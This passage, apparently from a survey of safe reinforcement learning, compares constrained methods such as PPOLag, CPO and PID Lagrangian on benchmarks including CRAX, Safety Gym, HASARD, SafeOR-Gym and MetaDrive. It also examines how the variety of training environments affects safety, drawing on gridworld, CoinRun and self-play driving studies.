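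The main comparison used the default clip range of 0.3 at every level. PPOLag's reward fell on all eight tasks between Level 1 and Level 3. Some loss is unavoidable on a harder task, so the table also shows how much of its reward unconstrained PPO kept:

| Task | PPOLag reward at Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Share kept by PPOLag, Level 1 to 3 | Share kept by unconstrained PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 34.3; 16.7; 7.0 | 20% | 70% |
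| Point Push | 26.6; 10.9; 5.8 | 22% | 77% |
| Point Circle | 89.9; 64.5; 53.5 | 60% | 100% |
| Reacher Reach | 100.2; 66.6; 18.5 | 18% | 100% |
| Humanoid Velocity | 2,443; 1,594; 844 | 35% | 48% |
| Humanoid Height | 2,793; 1,703; 1,984 | 71% | 74% |
| Spider Lift | 15.5; 4.9; 0.0 | 0% | 93% |
| Walker Pathway | 8,974; 6,823; 2,076 | 23% | 133% |

Much of PPOLag's loss of reward on several tasks was avoidable, because other methods did far better under the same cost limit. At Level 3 of Point Push, FOCOPS earned 40.8 at a cost of 24.3, seven times PPOLag's reward. On Reacher Reach, FOCOPS earned 125.4 at a cost of 24.2, against 18.5 for PPOLag. On Walker Pathway, even PPOCost earned twice as much as PPOLag at a lower cost. The gap between the last two columns does not by itself show that PPOLag failed, because unconstrained PPO can drive through extra hazards without losing much reward,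 and the best policy within the limit may also earn much less at Level 3. Nobody has tested whether a smaller clip range would have prevented the avoidable loss.

On Spider Lift, no method found a good solution at Level 3. PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO stayed within the cost limit, with rewards between 0.0 and 0.1 and costs between 1.1 and 1.6. Their agents gave up walking even though most of the allowed cost was unused. PPOCost and PPOSauté kept walking and earned rewards of about 17, but their costs were 116 and 107. The spider may be unable to walk well on its two middle legs, or the methods may not have found a way to do it.

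Costs well below the limit also suggest that agents are too cautious on easier tasks. On Humanoid Height at Level 1, unconstrained PPO had a cost of 20.2, so the limit of 25 should not have restricted the agent. Yet PPOLag had a cost of only 6.4 and earned a reward of 2,793, compared with 5,230 for PPO. Safe behavior need not be slow on this task, since a Lagrangian version of SAC earned 4,988 within the limit in a separate test.

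Tightening the cost limit also makes a task harder. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it, as expected if the return-cost frontier is steeper at low cost.

### Results that do not fit together

Some rewards rise from one level to the next when they should fall. On Point Goal, FOCOPS went from 37.2 at Level 1 to 73.3 at Level 2 and 63.6 at Level 3. P3O went from 33.6 to 64.1 and 56.0, and PPOSauté rose in the same way. Unconstrained PPO fell from 36.6 to 30.0 and 25.7.

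A cost limit cannot raise the best achievable reward, so FOCOPS's 73.3 at a cost of 24.6 means that an unconstrained agent could have earned at least as much. PPO may have trained badly, as it apparently did on Point Push, where PPOLag with a small clip range beat it, but that would not explain why P3O and PPOSauté, which are built on PPO, also doubled their reward. At Level 1 all eight methods scored between 27 and 37, while at Level 2 five scored between 17 and 30 and the other three between 61 and 73. The paper does not explain this clean split. Running those three methods on a different version of the task, or with a larger reward per goal, would easily account for it.

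The paper's revision is a likely source of such mismatches. Between the two versions, most Level 1 results changed, while nearly all Level 2 and 3 results stayed the same. On Reacher Reach at Level 1, the cost of unconstrained PPO rose from 41.5 to 84.8, and PPOLag's reward fell from 197.2 to 100.2. PPO's cost is now higher at Level 1 than at Level 2, where it is 74.1, even though Level 2 is meant to have more hazards. The researchers seem to have changed the task or its settings and rerun only Level 1. PPOSauté's Level 1 results mostly did not change, which may be why its reward on Reacher Reach is 176.6 in the main comparison but 24.8 in the sweep, at the same listed settings.

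The reliability of comparisons across levels therefore depends on how closely the runs match. PPOLag's decline on Point Goal is well supported, because its Level 1 reward was 34.8 in the earlier version and 34.3 in the later one. Its decline on Point Push is less certain. In the earlier version, its reward was 11.4 at Level 1 and 10.9 at Level 2, so almost all of the apparent drop between those levels comes from the rerun.

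### Counting the tasks within the limit

Tomilin and colleagues summarize safety by the share of tasks on which a method's average cost is below 25. This measure treats a cost of 25.3 in the same way as a cost of 100. On Point Goal at Level 1, FOCOPS had the highest reward of all, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 disqualified it, and PPOLag came first among the safe methods with 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. Since training aims for a cost of exactly 25, an agent that uses its whole budget will land on either side of the line largely by chance. The table compares the strict count with one that tolerates costs up to 28:

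| Method | Tasks out of 8 with cost below 25, at Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Tasks out of 8 with cost of at most 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained PPO | 2; 1; 0 | 2; 1; 0 |
| PPOCost | 7; 3; 2 | 7; 3; 2 |
| PPOLag | 7; 8; 8 | 8; 8; 8 |
| PPOPID | 8; 4; 7 | 8; 8; 8 |
| PPOSauté | 3; 2; 1 | 3; 2; 1 |
| P3O | 5; 6; 6 | 7; 7; 8 |
| FOCOPS | 6; 7; 7 | 7; 8; 8 |
| CRPO | 6 or 7; 5; 3 or 4 | 7; 7; 7 |

CRPO's counts are uncertain because two of its costs round to exactly 25.0, the limit. PPOPID's four violations at Level 2 halved its number of safe tasks, but their costs were only between 25.2 and 26.5. PPOCost and PPOSauté failed more clearly, with a cost of at least 33 in every violation. PPOCost's drop from seven safe tasks to three is partly due to the revision, because in the earlier version it was within the limit on only four tasks at Level 1. Its fixed weight still did much worse at higher levels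 than the adjustable penalties did.

A designer with a firm limit still has good reason to count 25.3 as a violation. But neither count measures usefulness. PPOLag's settings carried over for cost but not for reward. It stayed within the limit on every task at Levels 2 and 3, the best record of any method, but its reward fell to zero on Spider Lift and to a fifth of its Level 1 value on Point Goal.

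### Easier training first, and learning from images

If training directly on a hard task makes an agent overly cautious, training it on something easier first might help. Tomilin and colleagues tried two versions of this idea. In curriculum learning, the agent trains on easier levels before a harder one. In what they call safety transfer, the agent trains first without a cost limit and then with one.

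Curriculum learning improved performance on Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height. Safety transfer helped only on Walker Pathway. Agents trained directly on that task left much of their cost budget unused, and transferred agents made better use of it. The pattern was reversed on Point Goal. On one task, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit after the transfer, which suggests that an agent that has learned to ignore hazards can struggle to unlearn this. Walker Pathway may suit safety transfer because agents have little to unlearn there. Even at Level 3, unconstrained PPO had a cost of only 36.7 on Walker Pathway, compared with 461 on Point Push.

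All of these agents received direct measurements of their own motion and of nearby goals and hazards. A robot with only a camera has to work out where the hazards are from an image. Tomilin and colleagues therefore also trained agents on 64-by-64-pixel color images from a camera on the robot or outside it. They concluded that learning safe policies this way "remains largely unsolved".

Moving to images also required new settings. The policy network changed from four layers of 32 units to two layers of 256, preceded by an image-processing network, and the images were randomly shifted during training. The poor results could come from the difficulty of seeing hazards, from settings that do not yet suit the new networks, or from both. A sweep like the one on Point Push, where a single default accounted for more than half of the missing reward, would help to distinguish these causes.

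## Established methods on harder benchmarks

Other researchers have taken methods that worked on simple tasks and trained them from scratch on harder ones. Low scores in these tests are hard to interpret because the method may be unable to solve the task, its settings may not suit the task, the code may contain a mistake, or the task may have no good safe solution.

### A guarantee for every update

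Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed CPO to stay close to the cost limit throughout training, which Lagrangian methods cannot promise. At each update, CPO looks for the policy π that solves this problem:

maximize E[A_R] subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

Here π_k is the current policy, γ is the discount factor, and A_R and A_C are the advantages for reward and cost. The averages cover the states that π_k visits and the actions that π would choose there. D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and δ caps that difference. If the current policy has a cost of 20 and the limit is 25, CPO allows changes with a predicted cost increase of up to 5.

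That expected cost is only an estimate. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* explains, data from the current policy cannot give the exact cost of a policy that has not yet acted. A changed policy would visit different states, and the estimate ignores this. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the most that the new choice of actions changes the expected future cost in any state. With the paper's values of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the last term is about 5,600ε. If each step costs 0 or 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 200, so the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.035. In practice, CPO's safety depends on small updates and accurate estimates.

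In practice, CPO also approximates changes in reward and cost as linear, estimates them from samples, and shrinks the step until the estimates satisfy the limit. If no allowed step would bring cost within the limit, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch at every update, so it has no multiplier learning rate η to tune.

### Five small tasks in 2017

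Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on five tasks. In three, the agent was a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid, and it earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. In the other two, the point or the ant collected apples while avoiding bombs. The Lagrangian baseline used the same kind of policy update as CPO and a multiplier learning rate of 0.01, the better of two values they tried.

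CPO followed the limit almost exactly on the two point tasks and approximately on the others, while the baseline often overshot or overcorrected. To give CPO a safety margin on four of the tasks, a second network predicted the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, and CPO added this probability to the cost. The main learning curves for those tasks include this addition. In a separate comparison of true costs, CPO nearly satisfied the limit even without the margin, and the margin removed most of the remaining error.

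CPO still needed some tuning for each robot. The trace parameter for cost made no difference for the point robot, but it had to be below 1 for the ant and the humanoid. At 1, the algorithm greatly overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues chose 0.5 after searching over three values.

### CPO on Safety Gym

Two years later, Ray and colleagues ran CPO on the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks, with three seeds per task and a limit of 25. They expressed return as a share of what unconstrained PPO earned. They expressed excess cost, the amount above 25, as a share of PPO's excess:

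| Method | All 18 tasks: return; excess cost | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24; 0.03 | 0.35; 0.05 | 0.37; 0.00 | 0.00; 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33; 0.02 | 0.57; 0.01 | 0.37; 0.02 | 0.05; 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78; 0.59 | 1.01; 0.35 | 0.79; 0.36 | 0.55; 1.07 |

CPO removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost, and on Doggo it was slightly less safe than PPO. The Lagrangian methods removed almost all of the excess, which contradicted the 2017 result, but they earned almost no return with Doggo, so no method was both safe and useful on those tasks. Even across all three robots, TRPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 0.51 on Level 1 tasks to 0.15 on Level 2 tasks.

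Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors in its update and infer that these tasks are harder than the earlier ones. This explanation is incomplete because Lagrangian methods also rely on approximations. Another likely reason is that a Lagrangian multiplier keeps rising while cost exceeds the limit, until it outweighs even a consistent error in the estimates, whereas CPO calculates each update from scratch and can repeat the same error.

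Ray and colleagues' experiment was also harder for CPO than the 2017 one. They left out the network that predicted unsafe states, which removed the safety margin. Their cost estimates were probably noisier too, because each update for Point and Car used only 30 episodes (30,000 steps). In 2017, each update used about 3,300 episodes on the shortest task, 200 on the ant tasks and 50 on the humanoid task. An average over 30 episodes with randomly arranged hazards can easily be several units too low, which would lead CPO to allow more cost than it should.

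The contrast between the methods is less sharp in later results. CPO met the limit on average when Tetteh and Fleming tested it on PointGoal1, while all three Lagrangian variants tested by Spoor and colleagues failed to meet it on the goal task. Stooke and colleagues also made progress on Doggo using PID control, though under a looser limit.

### First-person tasks in a game engine

Safety Gym agents receive direct readings of where the hazards are. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, built six tasks in the engine of the video game Doom, where the agent sees only a first-person color image. Each task has three levels, and the higher ones add new mechanics as well as larger numbers:

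| Task | Reward | Cost | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Delivering weapons | Carrying too much | Obstacles, uneven ground | Acid pits, worthless decoys |
| Volcanic Venture | Collecting items | Touching lava | Platforms that change place | Platforms that also move up and down |
| Remedy Rush | Collecting health items | Picking up harmful items | Periods of darkness | Longer darkness, more harmful items |
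| Collateral Damage | Hitting distant targets | Killing bystanders | Fewer, faster targets | Still fewer and faster targets, more bystanders |
| Precipice Plunge | Descending a cave | Damage from falls | Irregular steps | Moving steps |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Exploding barrels | Harming bystanders or itself | More kinds of creature, moving faster | Still more kinds, moving faster again |

The researchers trained unconstrained PPO and five safe methods that also appear in *CRAX*: PPOCost, PPOLag, PPOSauté, PPOPID and P3O. They used five seeds per method and trained each run for 500 million steps. PPOPID did best overall. Its average costs settled near 50 on Armament Burden, Volcanic Venture and Precipice Plunge, and near 5 on the other three tasks. These values appear to be the cost limits, and PPOPID's average costs never exceeded them by more than about 5% at any level.

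Reward fell on every task. To find out how much of the loss was avoidable, Tomilin and colleagues had a person play ten episodes of each task at each level:

| Task | PPOPID reward, Level 1; Level 3 | Share kept | Human reward, Level 1; Level 3 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 9.0; 2.8 | 31% | 18.6; 9.0 | 48% |
| Volcanic Venture | 45.2; 25.8 | 57% | 57.1; 35.3 | 62% |
| Remedy Rush | 38.2; 13.5 | 35% | 51.0; 36.9 | 72% |
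| Collateral Damage | 43.3; 14.5 | 34% | 42.3; 16.4 | 39% |
| Precipice Plunge | 231.5; 54.0 | 23% | 243.1; 104.6 | 43% |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 26.5; 20.5 | 77% | 31.5; 37.1 | 118% |

The player's average costs at Level 3 were within all six apparent limits, so safe policies with much higher rewards exist for most of these tasks. On Collateral Damage, the player lost nearly as large a share of its reward as the agent did, which suggests that the task itself causes most of the drop. The comparison is rough because it uses one player and ten episodes, but gaps as large as those on Remedy Rush and Armament Burden are unlikely to be due to chance.

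The player often won through strategy. In Armament Burden, a player can discard heavy weapons far from the delivery zone so that new ones appear, perhaps closer. In Remedy Rush, night-vision goggles let the player see in the dark. None of the trained agents learned to discard weapons or consistently sought out the goggles, probably because neither action brings an immediate reward.

Other methods did worse at the higher levels. PPOCost, which uses a fixed penalty, earned a reward of 28.2 on Remedy Rush at Level 1 but only 0.01 at Levels 2 and 3, where its agents avoided harmful items by collecting almost nothing. PPOSauté's cost on Volcanic Venture rose from 62 to 75 to 247 across the three levels. Even PPOLag, which stayed within its cost limit on every higher-level task in *CRAX*, reached a cost of 9.7 on Remedy Rush at Level 3, almost twice the apparent limit.

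### Same settings, different results

Tomilin and colleagues used one list of settings for all methods, taken mostly from the defaults of a training library, and report no retuning by level. The scores therefore cannot show how well each method would perform after tuning on Level 3. But three of their other experiments show that some of the methods with low scores could do better.

The first experiment compared PPOPID trained for 100 million steps on each level in turn with PPOPID trained for 300 million steps on Level 3 alone. Training in stages raised the reward from 6.7 to 18.8 on Remedy Rush and from 11.5 to 15.3 on Collateral Damage, with costs still near the limit. On Remedy Rush, the staged agent also beat one trained on Level 3 for 500 million steps. Poor exploration must therefore account for part of the loss at that level.

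Another experiment simplified what the agent saw. Coloring each type of object uniformly raised PPOPID's reward on Armament Burden at Level 2 by 21%. Adding distance information raised unconstrained PPO's reward on Precipice Plunge by 34%. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from interpreting the image, and a better cost penalty would not fix that.

The third experiment used a much stricter safety rule. On Precipice Plunge at Level 1, where any damage from a fall now ended the episode, PPOLag earned 194, compared with 147 under the normal rule. A policy that climbs down without falling satisfies both rules, so the lower score came from a failure to learn that policy in training. On the other five tasks, the strict rule made PPOLag so cautious that it earned almost nothing.

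The choice of base algorithm also mattered. On Precipice Plunge at Level 1, PID control had a cost of 44 with PPO and 299 with TRPO. Its reward on Armament Burden fell from 9.0 with PPO to 0.4 with TRPO. On Safety Gym, by contrast, the Lagrangian version of TRPO had earned more reward than the Lagrangian version of PPO. TRPO may be less suited to image-based tasks such as Precipice Plunge and Armament Burden, or the shared settings may favor PPO.

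### Planning and scheduling problems

*SafeOR-Gym* moves from robots and games to industrial planning. Its nine problems include running power plants, managing stock and scheduling repairs. Some combine yes-or-no decisions, such as switching a generator on, with continuous ones, such as how much power it should produce. Two problems come in two versions, making 11 test cases. The researchers ran eight methods from the code library OmniSafe, with a cost limit of 25 throughout:

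| Problem | Main decisions | Steps per episode | Methods within the limit, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | How much to order | 30 | 8 |
| Grid storage | Generator output, battery charging | 24 | 6 |
| Unit commitment, two versions | Which generators to run, and at what output | 24 | 5; 5 |
| Power grid expansion | Where to build generators | 10 | 4 |
| Compressor maintenance, without and with random failures | When to repair, how much to produce | 31 | 1; 2 |
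| Blending | Purchases, flows between tanks, sales | 6 | 0 |
| Batch production, two separate problems | Batch sizes, on given machines in one case | 30 | 0; 0 |
| Air separation | Hourly output of liquid gases | 168 | 0 |

TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit in seven of the 11 cases and CPO in six, although TRPO-Lagrangian had clearly beaten CPO on Safety Gym. CRPO and FOCOPS each managed five and P3O four. The three remaining methods learn from stored experience, some of it collected by older policies. DDPG-Lagrangian and SAC with PID control each met the limit in one case, and SAC-Lagrangian in two. *SafeOR-Gym* suggests that the stored data may give misleading estimates of the current policy's cost. PID control had been the best method on HASARD, where it was combined with PPO, so its poor result with SAC is weak evidence about the controller itself.

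A limit of 25 is also much stricter in some problems than in others, because each problem has its own units and penalty weights. On the first maintenance problem, CRPO and CPO slightly exceeded the limit, with costs of 25.6 and 29.6, while SAC-Lagrangian's cost was 11,461.

### Constraints that interact

Task length does not explain the failures, since no method came close to the limit on blending, which takes only six steps. The mixture of discrete and continuous decisions is not enough to explain them either. Five methods handled unit commitment, which has both, while all eight failed on air separation, which has only continuous actions.

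*SafeOR-Gym* points instead to the structure of the constraints. In batch production, a small change in one decision can make a later one impossible. For instance, if the remaining stock falls just below the amount needed for a minimum batch, the simulator cancels the batch. Cost then jumps instead of changing smoothly, so gradient-based methods get little guidance. The effects of a decision may also appear only many steps later, when a machine is still busy or an ingredient has run out.

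The blending rules forbid overfilling tanks, and they also forbid material from flowing into and out of a blender at the same time. During training, CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CRPO eliminated violations of the storage limits but broke the flow rule more often. They ended with costs of 190 to 200 and almost no profit. A single total cost can fall even as one type of violation gets worse, which matters if that type is the more dangerous one.

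In air separation, agents first produced too much and overfilled the storage tanks. As some methods learned to produce less, they began to miss the daily demand. These explanations fit the training curves, but the researchers did not test them by removing one constraint at a time.

Standard optimization software can solve these problems while satisfying every constraint, so safe solutions exist even where the methods failed. In the inventory problem, the best possible reward is about 11,266. CRPO, the best of the eight methods, stayed safe but earned only 7,599, while a simple rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a threshold earned 10,949.

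### A hard task, bad settings or faulty code

The human player and the optimization software show that better safe solutions exist, but not whether a method failed because of its design or its settings. Changing the settings can have a large effect. In *CRAX*, a smaller clip range tripled PPOLag's reward on Point Push.

Tuning was limited on all three benchmarks. Ray and colleagues warned against reading their hand-tuned results as the best each class of algorithm could achieve. HASARD used one list of settings across methods and levels. *SafeOR-Gym* describes no search for the best settings on each problem, yet concludes that methods like CPO need sensitive tuning to balance reward and safety. These results are therefore better evidence of how the methods perform with particular settings than of how well they could perform after a thorough search.

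A failure with the old settings is still useful information for someone who lacks the resources to tune, because it shows that the method did not transfer without tuning. It misleads only when a researcher concludes that the algorithm could not solve the task under any settings.

Defenders of a method can also blame poor results on the implementation. This objection is weaker than usual for CPO on Safety Gym, because Joshua Achiam, the lead author of the CPO paper, also co-wrote the Safety Gym study. But the new version lacked the original safety margin. Running it on the five 2017 tasks would have shown whether it reproduced the earlier results.

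*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark built on Safety Gym and two existing code libraries, argues that a unified platform makes comparisons between algorithms more reliable. Such a platform removes many accidental differences in code, but a mistake in a shared component can affect every method, and common code does not ensure that all methods are tuned equally.

On some of the failed tasks, a proper hyperparameter search would take little time. Training took between 7 and 22 minutes per run on the two batch production problems, compared with several hours on unit commitment, where the researchers describe learning as slow. At about 7 minutes per run, testing 100 settings of CPO on one of the batch production problems would take around 12 hours on the same machine. If none of them met the limit, even with longer training, there would be a much stronger case that CPO fails because of the constraints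 themselves.

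## Safety and the number of training environments

The harder benchmarks mostly tested method transfer, because researchers trained a new policy for each task. Policy transfer depends instead on the set of environments in which the agent trains. An agent that has seen only a few layouts can learn to avoid the hazards in those layouts without learning to avoid hazards in general.

### Perfect in training, unsafe in new layouts

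Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, ran an early experiment on this problem. They used gridworlds, which were 5×5 maps with one lava cell and one goal. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava, and the episode ended after 50 steps if it had done neither. The gridworlds differed only in layout. The researchers trained agents on a fixed set of layouts and tested them on new ones, with no further learning. They counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering the lava as a catastrophe.

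The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate how much reward will follow from each available action. At test time, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Agents that performed perfectly on their training layouts still entered lava in new ones, even after training on 1,000 layouts. When they failed to reach the goal, they often walked into lava instead of running out of time. Catastrophes were about as common when the agent saw the whole map as when it saw only the 3×3 area around it and uncovered the rest as it moved, so hidden lava does not seem to be the main reason.

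Two additions significantly reduced these catastrophes. The first was an ensemble of nine networks, each trained separately from a different random start, whose estimates the agent averaged. In one unseen layout, following one of the networks alone would have taken the agent left into the lava, but the average favored a safe move. The second was a blocker, a separate network trained on the agent's recorded experience to predict whether an action leads straight into lava. If the predicted probability is too high, the agent tries its next-best action, and if the blocker rejects every action, the episode ends. With more than 100 training layouts, however, agents with the blocker reached the goal less often than plain DQNs, possibly because the blocker also rejected safe actions.

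### When the mistake comes before the danger

Kenton and colleagues then used CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. They removed every obstacle except lava and trained five PPO agents on each of four sets, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Neither a majority vote among the five agents nor an average of their action preferences significantly reduced catastrophes compared with a single agent, although both helped slightly with 10 training levels.

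The researchers suspect that the delay between a mistake and its consequence explains the difference. In the gridworld, the agent enters the lava one step after choosing the wrong action. In CoinRun, it makes a bad jump and lands in the lava several steps later, with no way to change course in the air. A fix that helps the agent recognize lava in the next cell does not help it judge a jump before takeoff. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of delay, because CoinRun also differed from the gridworld in visual complexity and learning algorithm, and its ensemble had five members instead of nine. A gridworld with slippery cells that carried the agent into lava a few steps later would have tested that effect on its own.

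The ensemble was still useful as a warning signal. Kenton and colleagues combined the five agents' value estimates, their predictions of future reward, into one score:

U = αμ + βσ

Here μ is the average of the five estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are fixed weights. A large σ means the agents disagree about how well things are going. The researchers ran the ensemble on 1,000 new levels and checked how well U predicted a fall into lava. After training on 10 levels, including σ improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead or after training on more levels.

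They propose using such a signal to call a human for help. In CoinRun, however, the signal works best one step before the agent hits the lava, when it is already in the air. By then, a human can help only if they can stop the machine in a way that the agent cannot.

Zhang and colleagues, in their 2022 evaluation, address delayed danger by limiting the expected future cost of an action instead of its immediate cost:

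Q_C(s, a) ≤ δ

Q_C(s, a) is the discounted cost the agent expects after taking action a in state s. With a discount of 0.99, a certain collision 20 steps ahead adds about 0.82 to Q_C, far above the limit of δ = 0.1, so the agent has to brake early. But it has to learn Q_C from its training environments. If the estimate is too low in a new layout, the rule permits the same fatal jump.

### Training and test roads in MetaDrive

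Some researchers moved to driving simulators partly because Safety Gym has no separate test layouts. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) chose the simulator MetaDrive over Safety Gym because MetaDrive can generate unlimited scenes, and used 100 for training and 50 others for testing. *SafeDreamer* (2023) reports that its car reached the destination in all ten evaluation runs on MetaDrive, but it trained and tested the car on the same road.

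Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) introduced the MetaDrive simulator and used it to measure how the number of training scenes affects test performance. MetaDrive builds each road network from blocks such as curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections, and fills it with traffic. The researchers trained PPO and SAC agents on sets of different sizes and tested them on separate scenes. Agents trained on a single map did much worse on the test set than in training. As the number of training scenes grew, test success kept rising, crashes and departures from the road fell sharply, and the gap between training and test performance closed.

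Li and colleagues trained two versions of PPO, one that subtracted a fixed penalty for each collision from the reward and one that used a Lagrange multiplier. After training on only a few scenes, both had high safety costs on the test set even when their training costs were low. More varied training reduced the test cost of both. The multiplier rises only in response to costs during training, so it does not rise if the agent has learned to avoid every collision on its few training roads.

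The constraint method still made a difference. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues placed broken-down vehicles and traffic cones on the roads, charged a cost of 1 for each step with a collision, and set a cost limit of 1 per episode for the constrained methods. These are the test results after 500,000 training steps:

| Method | Cost per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with a fixed penalty | 3.38 | 80% |
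| SAC with a multiplier under PID control | 1.90 | 71% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 3.33 | 21% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 1.82 | 48% |
| CPO | 1.71 | 21% |

The multiplier cut cost by almost half with both algorithms, and with PPO it also more than doubled the success rate. But all three constrained methods still exceeded the limit by at least 70%. Li and colleagues say constrained SAC satisfied the limit during training, so its test cost of 1.90 suggests that compliance did not carry over to new roads.

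Adding variety to the training scenes helped only when the added scenes resembled the test conditions. The researchers also tested agents on 100 real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. Training on more Waymo scenes improved the results, while training on more generated roads did not. In another experiment, they kept the training set at 100 scenes and changed only the mix of real and generated scenes. Agents did better on the real test set as the share of real training scenes increased.

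### 1.6 billion kilometers of self-play

In MetaDrive's single-agent tests, the other cars follow fixed rules or replay recorded drives. Self-play replaces these cars with copies of the learning agent, so the traffic becomes more skilled as the agent improves. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) uses self-play on a very large scale in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. It runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and one neural network controls them all. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs.

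GIGAFLOW has only eight base maps, with 136 km of road in total. The simulator randomly stretches, shears and mirrors these maps, places vehicles at random, and gives each vehicle its own destination, size and response to the controls. The number of maps is therefore a poor measure of how varied the training was. If every new starting layout counts as a new environment, as it did in the gridworld experiment, GIGAFLOW provides an almost unlimited number of them.

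GIGAFLOW includes safety in the reward and sets no cost limit. The reward combines progress to the destination with penalties for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, leaving the lane center, and harsh acceleration. The simulator draws different weights for each agent and gives them to the network as an input. Some agents therefore drive cautiously, while a few will drive against the traffic, and the others have to respond without knowing which agents are which. After training, an operator can choose a driving style by setting the weights. Lowering the weight on red lights, for example, makes the policy more likely to run them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also give the policy a weight as an input, but theirs changes in response to measured violations. Because GIGAFLOW's weights don't adjust in this way, the operator has to measure the crash rate they produce.

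Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. It beat the best earlier results on all three, including systems built for a single benchmark. Two of the benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, use short scenes from real recordings:

| Benchmark | Scenes | Collisions | The researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 1,118 | 15 | Nine from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians who did not react, two from other drivers running red lights |
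| Waymax | 44,097 | 187 | About 104 from the simulated traffic, 78 from scenes that began in a collision, five avoidable and the policy's fault |

Five avoidable collisions in 44,097 scenes is about one per 8,800 scenes. The researchers judged fault themselves, but they published videos of every reported infraction. The third benchmark, CARLA, has longer routes with staged emergencies, but it is a weaker test of driving on unseen roads because GIGAFLOW's training maps appear to be variants of CARLA's maps.

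Each of the 44,097 Waymax scenes covers less than 100 meters, so together they contain less than 4,410 km of driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite human rates of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States, and as many as one per 24,800 km in San Francisco. The benchmark is therefore too short to show whether the policy crashes less often than people do.

In a longer test under much easier conditions, the policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents. The test took place in GIGAFLOW itself, with less noise in how vehicles moved and more frequent control decisions than in training. All road users were copies of the same policy, with weights that put safety first. The result shows that cautious copies of this policy can share a road for a very long time without incident, but it does not show how safely the policy would drive among people.

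### Ten recorded scenes or fifty thousand

GIGAFLOW varied many things at once, so its results cannot show how much the number of environments contributed. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) varied that number directly, using self-play on sets of 10 to 50,000 nine-second Waymo scenes. Only the roads, starting positions and destinations came from the recordings. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, again without a cost limit.

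For the hardest test, they picked the 200 held-out scenes in which the recorded car's path crossed other paths most often. The policy drove one car while the others repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the policy's fault if the other road user was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it. The last column adds a penalty for driving very differently from a network that had learned to imitate 30 minutes of human driving:

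| Training scenes | At-fault collisions, self-play alone | At-fault collisions, with 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

With the reward unchanged, increasing the number of training scenes from 10 to 10,000 cut at-fault collisions by a factor of 11. Another 40,000 scenes brought no improvement, but the human data cut the rate by almost half even with 50,000 scenes. On ordinary held-out scenes, the human data lowered the rate from 2.1% to 0.7%.

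Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that the remaining collisions happen partly because most recorded scenes contain little interaction, so the agent only occasionally practices a difficult merge or an unprotected turn. Some collisions may also be unavoidable, because a replayed car can cut in without reacting to the policy.

A further experiment shows that the other drivers are part of the training environment. Agents that trained only against replayed human drivers, who do not respond to the agents' actions, caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of tests with such drivers. The rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when copies of the agents, which do respond, controlled the other cars.

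### Varied training or a better constraint method

Together, the driving studies are good evidence that varied training matters more than the choice of constraint method. A multiplier did not keep MetaDrive agents safe when they had trained on few roads. In the Waymo scenes, more variety reduced at-fault collisions about elevenfold without any constraint, while switching from a fixed penalty to a multiplier in MetaDrive reduced cost by less than half. The comparison is rough because the tasks and measures differ, and because the change in variety was extreme while the change in method was modest. None of these studies trained the same driver at large scale both with and without a cost limit.

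A constraint method pushes the agent towards a chosen level of cost during training, while varied training makes it more likely that the agent will behave similarly in environments it hasn't seen. GIGAFLOW's policy may be safer than any of the constrained MetaDrive agents, but nobody specified its crash rate in advance.

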